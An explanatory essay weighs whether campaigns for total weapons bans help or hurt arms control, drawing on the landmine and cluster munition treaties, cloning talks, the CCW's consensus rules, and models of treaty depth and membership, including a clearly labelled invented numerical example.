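# Do demands for total bans help or hurt arms control campaigns?

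## What a demand for a total ban is, and how weapons treaties are made

Arms control restricts how states develop, make, hold, trade or use weapons, usually by agreement between them. Governments negotiate these agreements, but campaigners have often pressed them to do so, and campaigners disagree about what to ask for. Some demand that states prohibit a weapon or a technology outright. Others ask for rules that leave it legal and reduce the harm it does. Campaigners have disagreed about this over landmines, cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter smaller bomblets), nuclear weapons and human cloning. The question came up again in September 2026, when lawmakers in the United States and Britain put forward bills to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that would exceed human ability in nearly all mental work.

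No single case can settle whether demands for total bans help or hurt arms control campaigns. In May 1996 a conference in Geneva finished revising the international rules on landmines. The revised rules stopped well short of a ban, but many people thought they were the strictest that governments would accept. Five months later, only about 50 governments publicly supported a worldwide ban. Yet 121 governments signed one in December 1997, according to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998); other accounts give 122.

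Talks on human cloning, by contrast, produced no treaty. In November 2003 India's delegate told the legal committee of the UN General Assembly that all states agreed on banning reproductive cloning, the use of cloning to produce a child, and disagreed only about how to do it. The committee then voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the subject for two years, according to the UN record of the meeting. The UN's chronology of the talks, *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, ends in March 2005, when the Assembly passed a nonbinding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

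### What makes a ban total

A total ban forbids every state to make, keep, transfer or use a thing, with no exceptions. A partial ban forbids only some versions or uses of it, such as cloning to produce a child but not cloning for research. Limits keep a thing legal but restrict who may use it, where and how.

The 1996 landmine rules are mostly limits. UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, describes them as rules that "regulate, but do not ban" the weapon. An army may lay anti-personnel mines, the kind that a person sets off, if it fences, marks and monitors the minefield, or if the mines destroy or disable themselves after a time. But the rules ban any anti-personnel mine that standard detectors cannot find, so like most weapons treaties, they combine limits with a partial ban.

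A ban can be total in the acts it forbids, the things it covers or the states it binds, and people who argue about total bans do not always mean the same kind.

The simplest difference between bans is which acts they prohibit. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war, but not their manufacture or storage. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also known as the Ottawa treaty, goes much further. Its members undertake "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines. The same article, quoted in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin 1997), a report from the negotiations, also prohibits developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, retaining or transferring the mines, or helping anyone else to do so. The only substantial exception lets a state keep some mines for training people to find and clear them, up to "the minimum number absolutely necessary",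 which several governments took to mean one or two thousand. No member may use those mines in combat, and the exception is the same for all, so the ban is still total for military purposes.

Defining the banned weapon is a separate matter, and often a more bitter one. The Mine Ban Treaty leaves out mines that a soldier sets off by remote command and anti-vehicle mines, even those with a device that explodes when someone tampers with them. The 1996 rules defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be set off by a person. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the laws of war, feared that armies would claim some other primary purpose for mines that were plainly anti-personnel. The Mine Ban Treaty, adopted in 1997, dropped the word "primarily."

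The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 forbids the same broad range of acts, but its definition of a cluster munition excludes weapons that carry fewer than ten bomblets and meet four further technical conditions. Petrova, in *Humanitarian Arms Control I*, calls both treaties total prohibitions of the weapons "as defined". A ban is total only for the weapons its definition covers, so a dispute over whether a ban should be total or partial may really be about which weapons the definition should cover.

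Campaigners who demand a total ban also want it to apply to every state, but a treaty's specific prohibitions bind only the states that ratify it. By September 2024, 164 states had ratified the Mine Ban Treaty, while China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States had not. A stricter treaty can also attract fewer states, because each stricter clause gives some government a reason to stay out.

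According to Maslen and Herby, the ICRC answered that few good rules start out universal. Two major powers voted against the 1899 prohibition of dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body, and some states took decades to ratify the 1925 Protocol, yet the vast majority of states have observed both. Petrova adds that some of these older prohibitions became customary law, which binds even countries that never joined. These examples are a reason to be patient with a strict treaty, but they don't show that every strict treaty will eventually be widely observed.

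### Where states negotiate

States usually negotiate over conventional weapons through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW. In the 1970s Sweden and other neutral and non-aligned countries tried to write prohibitions of particular weapons into the 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions, but the major powers blocked them. Separate talks then produced the CCW in October 1980, and it came into force in December 1983. The convention itself holds only general provisions. Its prohibitions and restrictions are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, lasers designed to blind, and unexploded munitions left behind by wars. States can add protocols and choose which ones to join. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, as of March 2025, lists 128 parties to the convention but 107 to the 1996 mine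 rules and 99 to the protocol on unexploded munitions.

The CCW works by consensus, so any one state can block a result. Its most recent conference, in Geneva in November 2026, shows how this can weaken a text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the drafting. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention) by 2028. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal had rival wordings. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", and overnight that became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still called for states to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate",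 and both were removed by half past three.

The mandate that remained gives a group of experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal force states will settle later. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold clearly wanted a treaty and regards the result as a failure. The Swiss ambassador who presided called it a "significant step forward", and the argument for that view is that the United States and Russia are still taking part in the talks. But the majority gave up nearly everything it had asked for without getting a negotiation in return.

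A self-selected conference, by contrast, gives full participation only to states that already accept its aim, and it can decide by vote. The model is the Oslo conference of September 1997, which settled the text of the Mine Ban Treaty. To take part in full, states had to sign a declaration that governments had drawn up in Brussels that June, committing them to a comprehensive ban on using, stockpiling, producing and transferring anti-personnel mines. Of the 156 states that came to Brussels, 97 signed, and the rest could go to Oslo as observers without a vote. If the participants failed to reach consensus, they could decide by a two-thirds majority.

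Velin reports that the chairman never called a vote. He and his helpers judged where most delegations stood and moved on, and everyone knew how a vote would have gone. The obvious drawback of this procedure is that the states whose weapons matter most are absent. One senior source told Velin that some details of the treaty had cut off Russia, China and India: "It tells others to go away."

This way of making treaties has precedents. Petrova notes that between the late nineteenth century and the Second World War states mostly decided on the laws of war by majority, and Maslen and Herby call the Ottawa process a "welcome return" to that tradition. On their account, the exception is the consensus rule, which the CCW inherited from Cold War arms control. The UN General Assembly, where the cloning talks took place, fits neither model, since every member state may take part and a majority can decide.

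### From a text to a binding rule

Agreeing on a treaty's text does not oblige any state to follow it. Delegates in Oslo adopted the Mine Ban Treaty on 18 September 1997, which fixed its wording. Governments began signing it in Ottawa on 3 December, and a signature announces that a state means to join. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, in this case by depositing a formal document with the UN Secretary-General. Many states need their parliament's approval first. A treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it, which for this one meant six months after the fortieth ratification. States that have ratified are then called states parties.

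The requirement of 40 ratifications was a compromise. The ICRC reminded delegates that the Geneva Conventions of 1949 had needed only two, and argued that even a few states applying the new rule would do some good and draw in others. Some governments wanted more than 40 because they worried about giving up mines before their neighbours did. The fortieth ratification arrived in 1998. Ireland had signed and ratified the treaty on 3 December 1997, but it did not come into force until 1 March 1999, according to Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* (2000).

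Two other clauses affect how firmly a treaty binds a state. The Mine Ban Treaty allows no reservations, which are declarations that exempt a joining state from part of a treaty. It allows withdrawal on six months' notice, but a state that is at war when the six months run out stays bound until the war ends.

Signatures are therefore a weaker sign of commitment than ratifications. Twelve states that had signed the cluster munitions convention had not ratified it by September 2024, about sixteen years after governments first signed it.

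### Three questions for every campaign

*Did the demand for a total ban move governments?* A government has moved if its policy or conduct changed towards the demand after campaigners made it. Dated counts of supporting states help to show this. More than 40 states supported a landmine ban in May 1996, about 50 in October, 97 in June 1997 and 121 that December. But a state destroying its own mines is much better evidence than a signature from a state that never had any. A change that follows the demand may also have other causes. Maslen and Herby attribute part of the success to the media attention that followed the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, the day before the Oslo conference opened. Early changes are easier to interpret. Belgium outlawed anti-personnel mines at home in March 1995, before Canada had proposed any treaty, so momentum behind the treaty cannot explain that decision.

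*Did the demand split the coalition?* The coalition includes campaign groups, sympathetic governments and bodies such as the ICRC. It has split when people who share the basic aim work against each other, by proposing rival drafts, voting against an ally's proposal or walking out. The two competing cloning drafts of 2003 are a very clear example. Argument within the coalition is normal and is only weak evidence of a split. Delegates in Oslo tabled at least 57 amendments, and Germany and Mexico clashed over how to check compliance, but the conference still produced one text.

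The hardest claim to establish is that the demand for a total ban crowded out a weaker agreement, and critics of total bans often make it too quickly. It requires that a weaker text existed or was in clear prospect, that the states whose consent mattered would have accepted it, and that it failed because supporters of the ban withheld their votes or effort. If the likely blockers would have refused the weaker text too, the demand for a ban did not prevent an agreement. On landmines, the weaker agreement survived. States had adopted the 1996 rules before the ban talks began, those rules came into force in December 1998, and the preamble of the Mine Ban Treaty calls on states to ratify them early. It is much harder to check whether the ban stopped governments from tightening the limits further.

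### The missing comparison

Nobody can directly observe the answer to any of these questions. Governments negotiated the landmine treaty only once, with a total ban as the demand, so we can't see what would have happened if campaigners had asked only for better fences and self-destructing mines. The nearest substitute is what participants believed would have happened. Delegates told Velin that China and Russia would not sign an unambiguous ban in the foreseeable future, and that weakening the text to suit the United States would not have brought them in. This testimony is useful, but it comes from a conference whose voting members had all endorsed a ban beforehand. Much of the written history also leans toward a ban. Maslen and Herby, for example, were in the ICRC's delegation in Oslo, and the ICRC had called for a ban since 1994.

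Comparing campaigns gives limited evidence about the effect of demanding a ban, because campaigns differ in so many other ways. Erickson points out in *Changing History?* that concern about landmines, cluster munitions and the arms trade emerged in the 1970s but made no progress against the superpowers. After the Cold War, all three issues led to treaties. Sweden and a few other countries had already wanted prohibitions in the 1970s, so a similar demand failed in one decade and succeeded in another. Anyone who looked only at the 1997 landmine treaty would risk crediting the demand with what the end of the Cold War had made possible.

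Campaigns that never took off leave another gap in the record. In the early 1990s, campaign groups discussed cluster munitions alongside landmines and decided to work on landmines alone. Historians know about that choice largely because a cluster munitions campaign later succeeded. Erickson cites Carpenter (2011), who traces the choice of causes to vetting inside networks of advocacy groups. If those groups favour causes they expect to win, the campaigns on record will make their methods look more effective than they are.

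The bias can also make the cautious strategy look more effective than it is. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a Canadian study of six arms control treaties, found that less restrictive agreements had preceded all six. This does not show that limits lead to bans, because the study covered only treaties that states concluded, and so left out any limits that were never followed by a stricter treaty.

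Human cloning is not a weapon, but it is included here because it comes closest to providing the missing comparison between a total ban and a partial one. The same governments had drafts of both before them in the same committee on the same morning.

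## The case for demanding a total ban

In October 1992 six groups, including Human Rights Watch and the Mines Advisory Group, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). Groups like these had gone to countries such as Cambodia, Angola and Mozambique to help people recover from wars, and had found farmland full of mines. Petrova's teaching text, *Anti-personnel landmines*, describes their reasoning. The simplest mines cost about three dollars, while clearing them was slow and expensive, so the groups concluded that they had to stop the supply as well. They also wanted to stigmatize mines so strongly that even fighters who could easily get them would hesitate to use them.

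Campaigners for a landmine ban did not think better rules would be enough. According to the ICBL's *Why the Ban*, no technical change or new rule on use could make a mine able to tell a soldier's footstep from a civilian's. Jody Williams, the campaign's coordinator, granted that laying a mine might be justifiable on the day of the battle, but said that when peace comes the mine is still there, "eternally prepared to take victims". Rules on use govern what soldiers do, and no soldier is there to follow them when a farmer steps on a mine ten years later.

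This is a strong argument about landmines, but it doesn't apply to every weapon, because it depends on the harm being much the same however carefully an army behaves. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019) report in *'Targeting Lethal Weapons'* that some people in the humanitarian field think autonomous weapons could reduce civilian deaths by removing human error. A humanitarian aim doesn't by itself favour bans either. The disarmament scholar Garcia defines humanitarian security regimes as ones that aim to "prohibit and restrict" harmful behaviour, which leaves room for limits short of a ban. The case for total bans as a general strategy therefore needs broader arguments, and campaigners and scholars have offered five.

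### A simple rule is easier to explain and police

If a villager finds a newly laid anti-personnel mine, nobody can tell from the mine alone whether the army that laid it broke the 1996 rules. That depends on how the army guarded the field, or on whether the mine will disable itself in time. Petrova notes that self-disabling mines had reliability problems, so even a mine of the permitted kind may stay dangerous. Any member state of the Mine Ban Treaty that laid the mine broke the treaty, and an aid worker or journalist can establish this without access to military records.

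Simplicity is also supposed to help with recruiting. Several scholars have argued that campaigners tend to choose issues they can sum up in one line for the public. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen doubt that this explains much. They argue that campaigners' choices depend more on professional networks, because the same experts move from one campaign to the next and take their methods with them. The campaign against "killer robots" started in 2013 even though, in their view, nobody could put the case for that ban in a simple, catchy message. If they are right, bans may be popular among campaigners partly out of habit, and their popularity is weak evidence that they work.

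The argument depends on people being able to tell easily what the ban covers. "No cluster munitions" sounds like a simple rule, but the 2008 convention needs a technical definition to settle which weapons count. A clear rule makes violations easier to spot but does nothing to punish them.

If simplicity matters as much as its advocates think, disputes under total bans should mostly be about facts, such as who laid a mine, while disputes under limits should more often be about interpretation, such as whether a fence was good enough. Outsiders should catch more violations of bans than of limits, and states should break bans less often. Campaigns against things that are hard to define should lose much of this advantage.

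### Who has to prove the case

Campaigners normally have to prove that a weapon does unacceptable harm before governments will restrict it, and many want to reverse that burden. *Reversing the Burden of Proof* (2012), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, describes a meeting where practitioners kept talking about making governments prove that a weapon does not cause significant humanitarian harm. By Petrova's account, governments that wanted to keep landmines had to show both that mines caused no serious humanitarian harm and that armies could not do without them, since being useful was no longer enough.

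Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, argues that groups with no military standing managed this by turning the armies' own legal commitments against them. Immanent critique, a term from critical theory, means judging an institution by its own stated principles and pointing out where its conduct falls short. The campaigners started from rules that governments already professed to accept, rather than arguing that war was wrong or that the laws of war were a sham.

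The most useful rule was proportionality, which governments added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. It prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage". The campaigners set out to change the estimates of both the harm and the advantage.

Campaigners documented the harm done by mines, which raised estimates of it. Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights published a report on mines in Cambodia in 1991, and reports on Iraqi Kurdistan, Somalia, Angola and Mozambique followed within three years. These groups became the experts because they had been to the minefields. But campaigners were not always careful with numbers. They occasionally claimed that women and children made up 90 per cent of mine victims, while Petrova cites estimates of about 30 to 40 per cent.

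Campaigners used soldiers' own words where they could to lower estimates of the weapons' military advantage. The ICRC concluded in a 1996 study of the military effectiveness of mines that their limited value was "far outweighed by the appalling humanitarian consequences". When Human Rights Watch later campaigned against cluster munitions, it pointed out that the US Army's 3rd Infantry Division had called them "losers" and "a Cold War relic" in its review of the 2003 Iraq War, because so many bomblets had failed to explode. Governments then had to respond publicly on a question that commanders and arms control diplomats had usually settled among themselves.

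This reasoning has a gap, because the law applies the proportionality test to a single attack, whereas the campaigners applied it to a whole type of weapon over decades of use. A minefield on a remote, well-guarded border might pass the test even if mines in general fail it. Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge the weapon as a whole, which favors a total ban, or to judge each use, which favors limits.

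Campaigners might have to demand a total ban because asking for limits concedes that some uses are legitimate. The discussion then moves to which ones, and armies know more about that than anyone else. Demanding a total ban avoids that concession, so armies have to defend each use they want to keep. However, a campaign for limits could publish the same field reports and might shift nearly as much of the burden of proof onto armies.

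A common objection is that governments give up only weapons they no longer need, so campaigners' arguments make no difference. Petrova (2010), in *Banning Obsolete Weapons or Reshaping Perceptions of Military Utility*, replies that a weapon's effectiveness is part of what the two sides dispute. Richard Price, who wrote an influential study of the landmine campaign, makes a related point about chemical weapons. Armies have often adopted weapons that offered no decisive advantage, so ineffectiveness cannot explain why states prohibited gas. French officers did not regard cluster munitions as obsolete. In 2005 a French general told a meeting at the French Senate that giving up bomblets would mean a considerable loss of capacity for defence on land.

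Petrova's reply, however, makes the theory hard to test. If a weapon's usefulness is always open to argument, a defender of the theory can say of any prohibited weapon that campaigners persuaded governments to stop valuing it. The fair test is what armies said and did about the weapon before the campaign began.

Reversing the burden of proof also requires evidence of harm and governments that feel obliged to answer it. Nobody had amassed such evidence about autonomous weapons when that campaign started. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* argues that advocates of a ban bear the burden and have not met it, partly because the laws of war already apply to these weapons and already balance military need against humanity. The burden can also shift back to a ban's supporters. Spoiler Alerts' *Withdrawal symptoms*, a newsletter piece by a critic of recent departures from the Mine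 Ban Treaty, traces how claims about the "enormous battlefield effect" of mines and cluster munitions in Ukraine spread through politics in Sweden, Denmark, Germany and Britain.

If demanding a total ban does shift the burden of justification, we should see governments that keep the weapon start giving detailed reasons for doing so and asking for narrow exceptions. We should also see some defence ministries lose arguments about the weapon even though they still want it. These effects should be weaker when campaigns seek only limits on similar weapons with equally good evidence of harm.

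### Stigma beyond the treaty's members

In this debate, stigma means the loss of standing a state suffers for using a weapon, whether or not the state has signed a treaty against it. Price, whom Petrova quotes, argued that once a type of weapon is politically and morally tainted, an army can no longer justify it just by showing that it is useful. The campaign group Landmine Action explicitly aimed to create stigma. A Duck of Minerva post on its strategy quotes its view that past prohibitions had mattered "far beyond their formal terms and official signatories".

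The blog post describes the most direct method as "persuasive humiliation". Campaigners publish pictures of victims and then use international meetings to criticise the states that use the weapon. A slower method is to hold a government to its own promises. In 1994 President Clinton called for the "eventual elimination" of landmines, and from then on critics could compare American conduct with that promise. Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* follows US policy over 25 years and argues that campaigners and sympathetic politicians kept drawing officials back into debate about the harm done by mines. The officials changed policy gradually, until the Obama administration announced in 2014 that the United States would almost entirely adopt the ban.

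Governments also watch one another. Erickson credits the landmine treaty with creating a new standard of "good" arms control policy. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that the landmine and cluster munition initiatives each set off a quick norm cascade, in which states adopt a new standard in rapid succession, even though the United States, Russia and China opposed both.

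An army that uses a weapon under limits can answer critics by saying it followed the rules, and the critics must then show which rule it broke. If a ban has made the weapon itself disgraceful, the army has no such answer. Limits may even make a weapon more respectable by defining a proper way to use it. Some critical scholars make a similar charge against bans, arguing that governments make the rest of their arsenals look acceptable by outlawing a few weapons. Petrova disagrees, and argues that the two treaties restrained American policy and damaged its legitimacy.

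This argument assumes that states outside a treaty care what its members think, which is more plausible for some states than for others. By September 2024 every NATO member except the United States had joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so American officials had to deal with allies who had renounced the weapon. Russia had no comparable reason to care what the treaty's members thought.

A real stigma should make states outside a treaty use and transfer the weapon less, especially if they have many allies in it. They should hold back even when the weapon would help them. Restraint at other times is not evidence of stigma, because a state that does not need mines would leave them in storage without a treaty. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in October 1992, the month the ICBL was founded and five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused that decision.

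### Exceptions spread

Limits allow a weapon under certain conditions, and a state that wants the weapon badly enough will usually decide that it meets them. An exception for countries in danger is the hardest to contain, since each government judges its own danger. Each use of the exception can also encourage another, because if one country keeps mines when it feels threatened, its neighbour has a better reason to keep them too.

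*Are landmines legitimate self-defence?*, a post on the political science blog The Loop, defends the Mine Ban Treaty as an unconditional commitment, even for members at risk. It treats Lithuania's 2025 departure from the cluster munitions convention as a further step in the same direction as leaving the landmine treaty, and asks whether states will go back to chemical weapons next.

That last step is speculation, but the worry about imitation has some support. According to Spoiler Alerts, Finnish politicians followed neighbouring countries in deciding to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, against the advice of Finland's defence forces. This suggests that one state's release from a ban encourages others to seek the same. But the treaty had no exception for states in danger, and its strictness did not keep these states in. A narrow exception might have kept some of them in, or might have made the treaty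 meaningless sooner.

The argument assumes that nobody can draft an exception that stays narrow. The Mine Ban Treaty's exception for training is a possible counterexample, since it favours no particular state. If the argument holds for exceptions for particular users or dangers, more and more states will claim them, including some with little need. Threatened members of a ban without exceptions, meanwhile, will mostly stay and comply. If they leave in groups instead, refusing exceptions has not worked as its defenders expected.

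### Room to settle

A campaign can also demand a total ban without expecting to get one. In ordinary bargaining, sellers who open with a high price often end up with more than those who open with a modest one. By the same reasoning, campaigners may get stricter limits by asking for a ban than by asking for the limits themselves. Governments tightened the rules on mines in 1996 while the ICBL and the ICRC were calling for a ban, which fits this pattern, although the casualties alone might have led them to do so. Psychologists have run experiments on whether an extreme request makes a moderate one more acceptable.

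This argument conflicts with the other reasons for demanding a ban. The ICBL called a complete ban the only real solution, and a campaign cannot say that while signaling that it would settle for less. Governments have little reason to justify their weapons or fear disgrace if they think the demand is a bluff. But if they believe it, they may see no point in offering limits, because limits will not end the campaign.

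Campaigners can sometimes get around the difficulty by accepting a narrower definition of the weapon, which still lets them call the result a ban. Petrova notes that in 2004 Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch used a broader definition of cluster munitions than the one in the 2008 convention.

A high opening demand can help only if the reluctant governments are still negotiating and someone has the authority to accept their offer for the campaign. A conference that governments choose whether to join meets the first condition poorly, because the most reluctant governments have no vote there. If the tactic works, we should see reluctant governments offer more after the demand for a total ban than they did before it, and campaigners accept the offer. If those governments repeat or withdraw their old offer, the demand gained nothing.

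## The case for asking for limits first

The governments least willing to accept a ban often own most of the weapons. In November 2011, three years after other states had agreed to ban cluster munitions, the United States urged a CCW conference in Geneva to adopt a weaker protocol on them. In *Now is the Time to Conclude a Legally Binding CCW Protocol*, Spector (2011), the head of the American delegation, said that major users and producers outside the ban held 85 to 90 per cent of the world's stocks. These states were not going to join the ban, so Spector called the protocol "the only chance" of binding them to any rules.

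Most people who prefer limits or partial bans argue that weapons do harm where armies hold and use them, so campaigners should find out what the states that hold a weapon would accept. In this view, once those states have joined a treaty, campaigners can press them to tighten it.

### What possessor states offer

The 2011 draft banned all cluster munitions made before 1980 and limited the use of newer ones. After a transition of up to twelve years, armies could use the newer weapons only if those weapons had a safeguard against leaving live bomblets behind or failed less than 1 per cent of the time. In *CCW Protocol on Cluster Munitions Would Have Immediate and Tangible Humanitarian Effect* (2011), a U.S. State Department press briefing, the department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, said that the 1980 rule alone would outlaw over 2 million American munitions. These held more than 100 million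 bomblets and made up about a third of the American stockpile.

Koh added that this was more than the ban had prohibited for all its members combined. Human Rights Watch (2011), addressing the conference on behalf of the Cluster Munition Coalition, replied that the ban's members had held close to 200 million bomblets and had destroyed more than 60 million. So Koh's claim is true of the bomblets members had destroyed by then, but not of all those they had promised to destroy.

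Bill Lietzau, a Pentagon official at the same briefing, thought the long transition was a good sign. He argued that a government that asks for time intends to comply and knows it must first change its weapons and operations. Koh also said the protocol would not compete with the ban, since any state could still join the stricter treaty. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 106-2* had similarly concluded that the Mine Ban Treaty did not remove the need for the 1996 limits on landmines, since several major producers had not signed it.

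States can also strengthen limits step by step. The CCW's 1980 mine rules covered only wars between states. The Arms Control Association's *Filling the Gaps in the Conventional Weapons Convention* notes that fighters routinely killed civilians with mines in the civil wars of Angola and Mozambique. The United States made closing this gap a major objective, and the 1996 revision extended the rules to civil wars.

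The harshest critics of total bans say a ban is not worth having if the states that possess the weapon do not join. Groves and Bromund (2010) argue in *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention* that a ban among states that have already decided to give up a weapon "serves no purpose". They wrote the paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. They object that the Mine Ban Treaty allows no reservations and relies on its members to report their own stocks honestly. They also think mines save soldiers' lives, and cite one simulation in which an American platoon defended the edge of a wood against about seven times its number. With anti-personnel mines, the platoon held its position every time and the attackers lost 94 per cent of their force. Without mines, the attackers overran it every time and lost 25 per cent.

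Simulated battles don't measure the harm that mines do to civilians after the fighting ends, which is the campaigners' main complaint. Groves and Bromund respond to that complaint by pointing to self-destructing mines. They report that the Pentagon found that 99.99 per cent of these mines destroyed themselves as designed, based on tests of about 67,000. Even if the mines perform somewhat worse in wartime than in tests, they are much less dangerous than mines that stay live for decades. A total ban prohibits both kinds, so an army gains no legal advantage by switching to the safer one.

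### Depth and membership

Whether a ban among willing states achieves anything depends on what they would have done without it. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. They compare states to school orchestras, which make few mistakes partly because they choose easy pieces. Likewise, states comply with most treaties because those treaties require little change. SALT II, a Soviet-American agreement of 1979, limited missile launchers and bombers but left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

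On this definition a total ban can be shallow, because a state without mines gives up nothing by renouncing them. Groves and Bromund make this complaint, but it doesn't fit every state that joins a ban. Human Rights Watch named France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom as big users, producers or stockpilers of cluster munitions that had joined the ban on them. It also made the same complaint about the 2011 draft, which in its view required nothing of the United States beyond what American policy already required, and would have let the country keep munitions it had already decided to give up.

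Deeper commitments also need stronger enforcement. Downs and colleagues model two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent and punish cheating by raising tariffs again. The threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of endless punishment sustains a cut of only about 37 per cent. The landmine and cluster munition bans have weak penalties for cheating, so if weapons work like tariffs, members will comply only while the weapon is worth little to them. States that felt newly threatened have recently left the Mine Ban Treaty, which fits this prediction.

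But the same article offers some support for a self-selected conference. Downs and colleagues discuss admitting only states that will rarely need to cheat, so that members can set and enforce a higher standard. They also warn against consensus for its own sake. Governments agreed on a plan to clean up the Mediterranean by dropping every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased. Downs and colleagues wrote "We do not know" about whether states must choose between a deep treaty and a broad one.

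Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the trade-off between wide membership and strict terms appears only when every member must adopt the same policy. Suppose eleven states vote on a single pollution level. If they all join, they adopt the level the sixth-cleanest state prefers. If only the five cleanest join, they adopt the level the third-cleanest prefers, so the smaller treaty is stricter. Gilligan then lets states bargain over separate obligations. In one example, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2. A treaty among the four leaves total emissions at about 3.5 units, while a treaty among all five leaves about 2.2. The four also cut their own emissions further in the larger treaty, because the fifth gives them something in return.

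A total ban sets an identical policy for every member, since all must go to zero. Limits can differ between states, or at least affect them differently, as a cutoff date does. If Gilligan is right, it is mainly bans that force a choice between depth and membership, and negotiators who settle for limits can often avoid it.

His model leaves out several things that matter for weapons. It assumes that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts, so no state can refuse and still benefit from the others' restraint. He acknowledges that this is a simplification. The model also assumes that the amount each state wants to pollute is fixed, whereas the number of mines an army wants depends on what its neighbour has. Finally, it leaves out stigma, which limits may weaken by making a weapon look acceptable.

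Other theorists mostly studied pollution too, and they disagree. In *Towards a Better Climate Treaty*, Barrett (2002) thought the Kyoto Protocol's negotiators should have worked out how to get broad participation and full compliance before they set any targets. In a paper on consensus treaties, Barrett showed that countries can often do better with a treaty that is "broad but shallow". But in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, Barrett (1998) found that the number of countries able to sustain full cooperation ranges from fewer than three to at least 200, depending on the problem. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* reports that, in its model, broad, shallow agreements are short-lived, while narrow, deep ones last.

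In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) doubt that a treaty's depth is a single quantity. Weapons treaties support this view, since a ban can be strict about the acts it prohibits but define the weapon loosely.

### An invented example

The disagreement is easier to see with numbers. Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose that a weapon injures 1,000 people a year, and that campaigners must choose between a total ban that only some states will join and a limits treaty that all states would accept if negotiators could conclude it. Five quantities decide which does more good:

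- *p* is the share of the harm caused by states that join the ban.
- *c* is the proportion by which those states cut the harm they cause.
- *s* is the cut made by states outside the ban because of spillover, meaning a change in outsiders' behaviour that the treaty brings about.
- *r* is the cut that a limits treaty would produce everywhere.
- *q* is the chance that states reach such a treaty.

The ban does more good if *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*s* is greater than *q·r*.

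Let *c* be 0.95, *r* be 0.3 and *q* be 1, so that the limits treaty is certain and prevents 300 injuries. If the ban's members cause 40 per cent of the harm, the ban prevents 380 injuries even without spillover, more than the limits treaty does. If they cause only 10 per cent, it prevents 95 without spillover. The ban then does better only if it also leads outsiders to prevent more than 205 of the 900 injuries they cause, which requires *s* to be above about 0.23. That would be a large effect on states that refused to join.

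If the limits treaty is not certain, the ban needs much less help. Here is the case where members cause 10 per cent of the harm:

| Chance of a limits treaty (*q*) | Injuries it prevents on average | Spillover the ban needs to do better (*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | above 0.23 |
| 0.75 | 225 | above 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 150 | above 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 75 | none |

Below a chance of about 0.32, the ban does better even if it has no influence on outsiders.

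The formula assumes that states will conclude a ban, which favours the ban. If the ban covering 40 per cent of the harm had a 60 per cent chance of being concluded, it would prevent 228 injuries on average, fewer than a limits treaty that was sure to be concluded.

The formula also assumes that campaigners can have only one of the two treaties, which Koh denied. If both existed, the small ban would prevent 95 injuries and the limits treaty would prevent 270 of the outsiders' 900. The total, 365, is more than either treaty would prevent alone. Demanding a ban would then do harm only if it made the limits treaty less likely, which is crowding out. In this example, with no spillover and a limits treaty that was otherwise certain, the ban campaign would do more harm than good if it lowered the chance of that treaty below about 0.76.

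### How advocates of a ban answer

Advocates of a ban reply that *q* is often low, because limits treaties stall as well. The CCW works by consensus, so the states that limits are meant to win over can also block them. The CCW never adopted the 2011 draft, and The Monitor's *United States*, a country report from the campaigns' own research project, says the United States has not proposed further CCW talks on cluster munitions since. Still, besides the 1996 mine rules, the CCW produced a protocol on unexploded munitions in 2003, about two years after talks began, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.N. Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*.

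A low *q* is a weaker argument for a ban when the ban's supporters helped make *q* low. Human Rights Watch told the conference that 76 CCW members, or two-thirds, had joined or signed the ban, and urged delegates to reject the draft.

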